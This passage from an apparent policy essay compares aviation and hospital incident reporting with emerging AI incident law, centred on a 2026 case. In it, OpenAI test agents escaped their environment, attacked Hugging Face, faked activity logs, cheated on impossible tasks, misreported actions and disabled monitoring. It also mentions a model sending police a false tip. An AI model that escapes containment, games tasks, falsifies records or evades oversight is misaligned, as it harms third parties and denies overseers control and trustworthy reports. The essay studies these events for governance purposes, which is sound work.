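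Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust in the English National Health Service, made a more thorough attempt. In 2016 it began replacing disciplinary responses with Dekker's restorative approach. Kaur, De Boer, Oates and colleagues evaluated the change in *Restorative just culture* (2019), using staff interviews and the trust's records of costs, suspensions and absence. They found that suspensions and dismissals had fallen and reports of adverse events had risen. They estimated the financial benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1 percent of the trust's total costs.

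Fewer suspensions benefit staff, and a trust can easily measure them. But managers had decided to suspend fewer people, so the drop mostly shows that they carried out the policy. The study did not establish that patients came to less harm. It had no comparison trust, and its authors included Dekker and two Mersey Care executives.

### What a rising count means

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. If hospital staff report 20 of 100 medication errors one year and 40 errors the next, the number of errors may have doubled, the share reported may have doubled, or both may have changed. Managers cannot tell which from the count alone. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how many patients the hospital treated.

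AOPA notes that pilots often file ASRS reports to qualify for the waiver, so the reports probably also over-represent events in which someone may have broken a rule. People have less reason to report a hazard that exposes nobody to a penalty.

Other data can sometimes help show whether a rise in reports reflects more incidents or more reporting. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) counted 22,372 reported strikes in 2024, 14 percent more than in 2023, while traffic grew by only 3 or 4 percent. At certificated airports, the rate of reported strikes has been rising since 2000, but the rate of damaging strikes below 1,500 feet has stayed level. Damage is harder to overlook than a smear on the fuselage, so the rate of damaging strikes should depend less on people's willingness to report.

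Between 2000 and 2024, the average weight of the birds in strike reports fell by 64 percent. The FAA attributes this to pilots and airports now reporting small birds that they would once have ignored. This explanation is persuasive because the populations of most large species grew over recent decades, so a shortage of large birds cannot account for the fall.

But better reporting does not explain the whole increase. The rate of damaging strikes rose at heights above 1,500 feet and at general aviation airports, which mainly serve private and business flights, so the danger is probably growing in both places.

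The same difficulty arises in judging how much no-blame rules contributed to aviation's falling accident rate. The crash of TWA 514 led both to ASRS and to an FAA requirement that large airliners carry equipment to warn crews when they are flying too close to the ground. Crashes of that kind later became much rarer, but it is hard to separate the effect of pilots' reports from that of the warning equipment. Airlines also began training crews to question their captains, engines became more reliable, and regulators tightened other rules. Reports probably helped guide some of these changes, but we can't observe what would have happened without them.

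### Reports without investigation

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who studies how organisations manage risk, argued that health services had learned the wrong lesson from aviation. He said they had concentrated on collecting as many reports as possible and had done too little with them. Managers treated the number of reports as a measure of safety, or of a healthy culture, when a report's main use is to prompt an investigation. Airlines and aviation authorities, by contrast, have specialists who investigate the important reports and make sure that changes follow.

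The American inspectors' figures support him. In the 2012 study, staff had reported 40 of the sampled harm events. Hospitals investigated 28 of these and changed a policy after five. For a quarter of events, the people responsible for monitoring safety and changing policy could not access the information. In the 2025 study, hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events on which the inspectors had enough detail, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

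No organisation can investigate every report, so some selection is necessary. Hospitals told the inspectors in 2012 that they had picked the events most likely to teach them something. Danish air traffic control evaluates every report but reserves full investigation for the more serious ones, including all losses of separation. A large collection of reports can also reveal a pattern that no single report would, as Denmark found with its runways. These arguments justify limiting investigations only when an organisation chooses carefully or studies the collection. In the later study, some hospitals declined to investigate because they regarded the harm as an expected side effect or a known risk of treatment, which can make a preventable problem seem normal.

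Aviation is not immune to this criticism either, as the neglected data on close encounters before the Potomac collision shows.

How a scheme protects reporters also affects what investigators can do. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, its analysts can no longer call the pilot to ask what the cockpit display showed. Danish investigators must keep the reporter's name from almost everyone else, but because they know it themselves, they can interview the controller face to face and compare the account with radar and voice recordings. They have ten weeks to finish a report recommending changes, and twice a year they review recent cases with groups of controllers.

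## Applying the model to AI incidents

Many hospitals collected reports but investigated few of them. The same could happen under AI law, because the rules so far require companies to report certain incidents but do not require an outside investigation. In California, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, did not even have to be reported.

### What companies must report

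The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes, so near misses do not count. The harm can be a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report anything else (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The Act's original timetable made Article 73 applicable from 2 August 2026. But the article covers high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for those systems, so companies may have little to report under it for some time.

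California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report within 24 hours to whichever authority is best placed to act. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York has since adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

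California's legislators deliberately narrowed the law. An official analysis for the State Assembly lists an amendment limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reported that legislators also weakened a duty to report hacking, so that it applied only where there was physical harm.

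Federal guidance, published in October 2026, is much broader but voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance's central term, a "control incident", as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, and near misses have a separate category. Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and look for root causes. Of the three, the guidance is closest to Annex 13, which treats the difference between an accident and a serious incident as a matter of luck. Days earlier, a White House task force had said that developers must disclose incidents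 immediately, but an official was still designing the process.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would require developers of the most advanced AI models to report incidents and undergo independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also override some state law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

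### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. About 700 of them escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The law's wording largely explains this. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the loss-of-control category. The deception category comes closer to applying, because the agents faked parts of their own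 activity logs during a test of hacking rather than deception, but the state would still have had to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation either.

The main outside investigation therefore took place at OpenAI's invitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI had planned for two days but twice invited them back to fill gaps. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about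 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed, and agents given those tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The attack would probably have been less likely without the impossible tasks, so they meet ICAO's definition of a contributing factor. An Annex 13 report could easily include this finding without deciding whether OpenAI was negligent in using them.

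The investigation fell well short of Annex 13 in other ways. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, yet the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. Reason would have looked for latent conditions in these places. After the Potomac collision, the NTSB could ask why the FAA had not acted on earlier warnings, but METR had agreed not to ask the equivalent question about OpenAI.

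OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. In aviation, the usual worry is that witnesses will hold back, but here the investigators also had a reason to do so, because their access depended on the company's goodwill.

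Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

### The lawsuit over the same facts

Several public bodies had legal powers, but they wanted to know what OpenAI had done wrong. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reported that a Senate subcommittee planned an inquiry and had sent the company 16 questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

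The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. It asks the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

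Some facts appear in both the investigation and the lawsuit. During the test, OpenAI had intentionally switched off filters that normally stop one of the models from helping with cyberattacks. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not assess this because it was out of scope. A safety investigator would call the missing filters a contributing factor and recommend running such tests differently. In the complaint, removing safeguards during experiments is part of the evidence that OpenAI endangered the public.

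The state also used OpenAI's own disclosures. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's admission that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. He also cited its published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Hoefer had warned two weeks earlier that a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. After this lawsuit, other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish less.

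But the case also shows that voluntary disclosure can miss incidents. Xinhua's account of the complaint gives two counts of the times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing: the company told investigators of more than 80, but had made only 27 public. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they are comparable, about two-thirds of the incidents became known outside the company only because investigators with legal authority asked. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out over something every major AI lab had found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

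American aviation law would not have kept METR's report out of this case. Section 1154(b) covers only the NTSB's reports, and only in suits for damages, but California mainly seeks court orders and penalties. The researchers who spoke to METR also lacked the protection that Annex 13 gives witness statements.

### What the proposals borrow from aviation

The idea of an air-accident board for AI predates the Hugging Face breach. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommended an independent agency, modelled on the transport boards, to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. They also wanted three kinds of reports: compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, journalists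 and watchdogs. They had learned from healthcare that voluntary reporting alone misses incidents. The breach supports the case for outside reports, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. The FAA, for example, handed its own scheme to NASA because potential reporters feared penalties. Wei and Heim suggested separate systems, such as a voluntary one modelled on the FAA's and another through which citizens' complaints could lead to audits. The rarity of combined systems does not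 prove that one would fail, but California's use of OpenAI's disclosures illustrates the conflict they had in mind.

The most detailed recent plan is GovAI's. Most of its seven recommendations have a counterpart in aviation:

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The duty to investigate serious incidents |
| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | No close counterpart |
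| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | The accident investigation authority |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Aircraft registration |
| Specify what data developers must keep | The duty to guard wreckage and recordings |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | The FAA's waiver of penalties |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share the lessons | The duty to reply to safety recommendations |

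The first three would have made the most difference in July. They would probably have made the breach reportable in California and put an outside investigator in charge of the scope. The last goes further than Annex 13, which lets a state reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

### Defining and reconstructing an AI incident

An investigation agency would need to know which events to investigate, but "AI incident" has no agreed definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near harm. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700. Totals from different sources are therefore hard to compare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent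 root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents at four companies, about half the number California attributes to OpenAI alone.

This is a serious problem for statistics but a smaller one for investigation. ICAO defines incidents broadly and requires states to investigate only a narrower class of them. The federal definition of a control incident could serve as the broad definition for AI agents, and regulators could then set a threshold for compulsory investigation. That definition would not help much with harms where no agent has crossed a boundary, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.

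Reconstructing an AI incident is difficult because agents do not behave identically each time, and current tools cannot reliably explain why a model produced a given output. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) acknowledges this limit and proposes that a government agency have access to the systems involved.

Unlike an air accident investigator, an AI investigator can run the event again if the developer has kept the model, the instructions and the test environment. Investigators can then repeat the test many times, changing one condition at a time. If the agents stopped looking for ways to cheat once every task was possible, that would be direct evidence that the impossible tasks contributed to the attack. Restaging days of interaction among 1,200 agents would be much harder than rerunning a single agent. The Decoder reports that METR wants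 investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data and, ideally, test what happens when developers remove parts of that data.

Investigations depend on good records, and AI agents, unlike aircraft, can interfere with them. METR estimated that over 7 percent of the transcripts it studied contained actions that the agents had deliberately misreported, though only in small trials. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message records before OpenAI copied them, but could not rule it out. Rules on preserving data will be of limited use unless developers store the logs where agents cannot access them.

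There were so many records that METR had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. Air accident investigators also rely on the manufacturer's engineers, but they have more opportunity to check the engineers' work themselves.

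Trade secrets limit what investigators can publish. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. Those details could be important to another company trying to avoid the same failure. As in aviation, an AI authority could work with the company's engineers in confidence and then publish what others need to know. Unlike in METR's arrangement, the authority would make the final decision about what to publish.

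### Whom a safe harbour would protect

Aviation's protections mainly cover individuals and the records of what they said. An AI safe harbour could instead protect the company. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would shield companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework" but penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The argument for protecting a pilot does not transfer easily to a company. Unlike a pilot who misreads a chart, a company that runs a test with its filters off has acted deliberately, usually with time to consider the decision. The FAA does not waive penalties for deliberate violations. An engineer who notices something odd in the logs is a closer match for the pilot, and a safe harbour for the company would not stop it from dismissing her. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, but according to the California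 State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from that protection.

Confidentiality is also harder to provide for AI incidents. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and keep the useful details without identifying the pilot, because many other pilots could have written it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A detailed report would often identify the company even without its name.

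Critics of immunity also worry about deterrence. The Institute for Security and Technology relies on liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", to back up developers' other obligations. Those obligations can be weak on their own. California, for example, cut the maximum penalty under SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. Immunity could leave victims to bear their own losses. Hugging Face and its customers had no part in OpenAI's decisions, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about them.

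These are good arguments against broad immunity, but they are much weaker against a rule that protects only the report. Under such a rule, a regulator could not use the report against the company or pass it to a plaintiff, but a court could still order the company to hand over its logs and emails. Hugging Face could still sue and use those records to prove its case. Annex 13 similarly directs police to the original source of a record.

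Lawmakers could add conditions like the FAA's. The company would have to report on time and preserve the evidence. A company that broke the rules deliberately would not qualify, nor would one that claimed protection repeatedly. If lawmakers also copied the FAA's exclusion for accidents and crimes, OpenAI would probably not have qualified after the attack on Hugging Face. It might have qualified by reporting the irregular activity in May, when a warning would have been more useful.

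That assumes OpenAI understood in May what it was seeing, but the state alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. Even with a safe harbour, a company cannot report something it has not noticed. In another example from Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it only in late September. A reporting deadline that runs from when the company *should have known*, like the FAA's, would give AI companies a reason to monitor their agents closely.

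It is also unclear whether such narrow protection would persuade a company to report. Keeping the report confidential may not help the company much if a court can obtain the logs anyway. For near misses, an AI regulator could also waive its own fines, as the FAA does, while leaving anyone harmed in a later incident free to sue.
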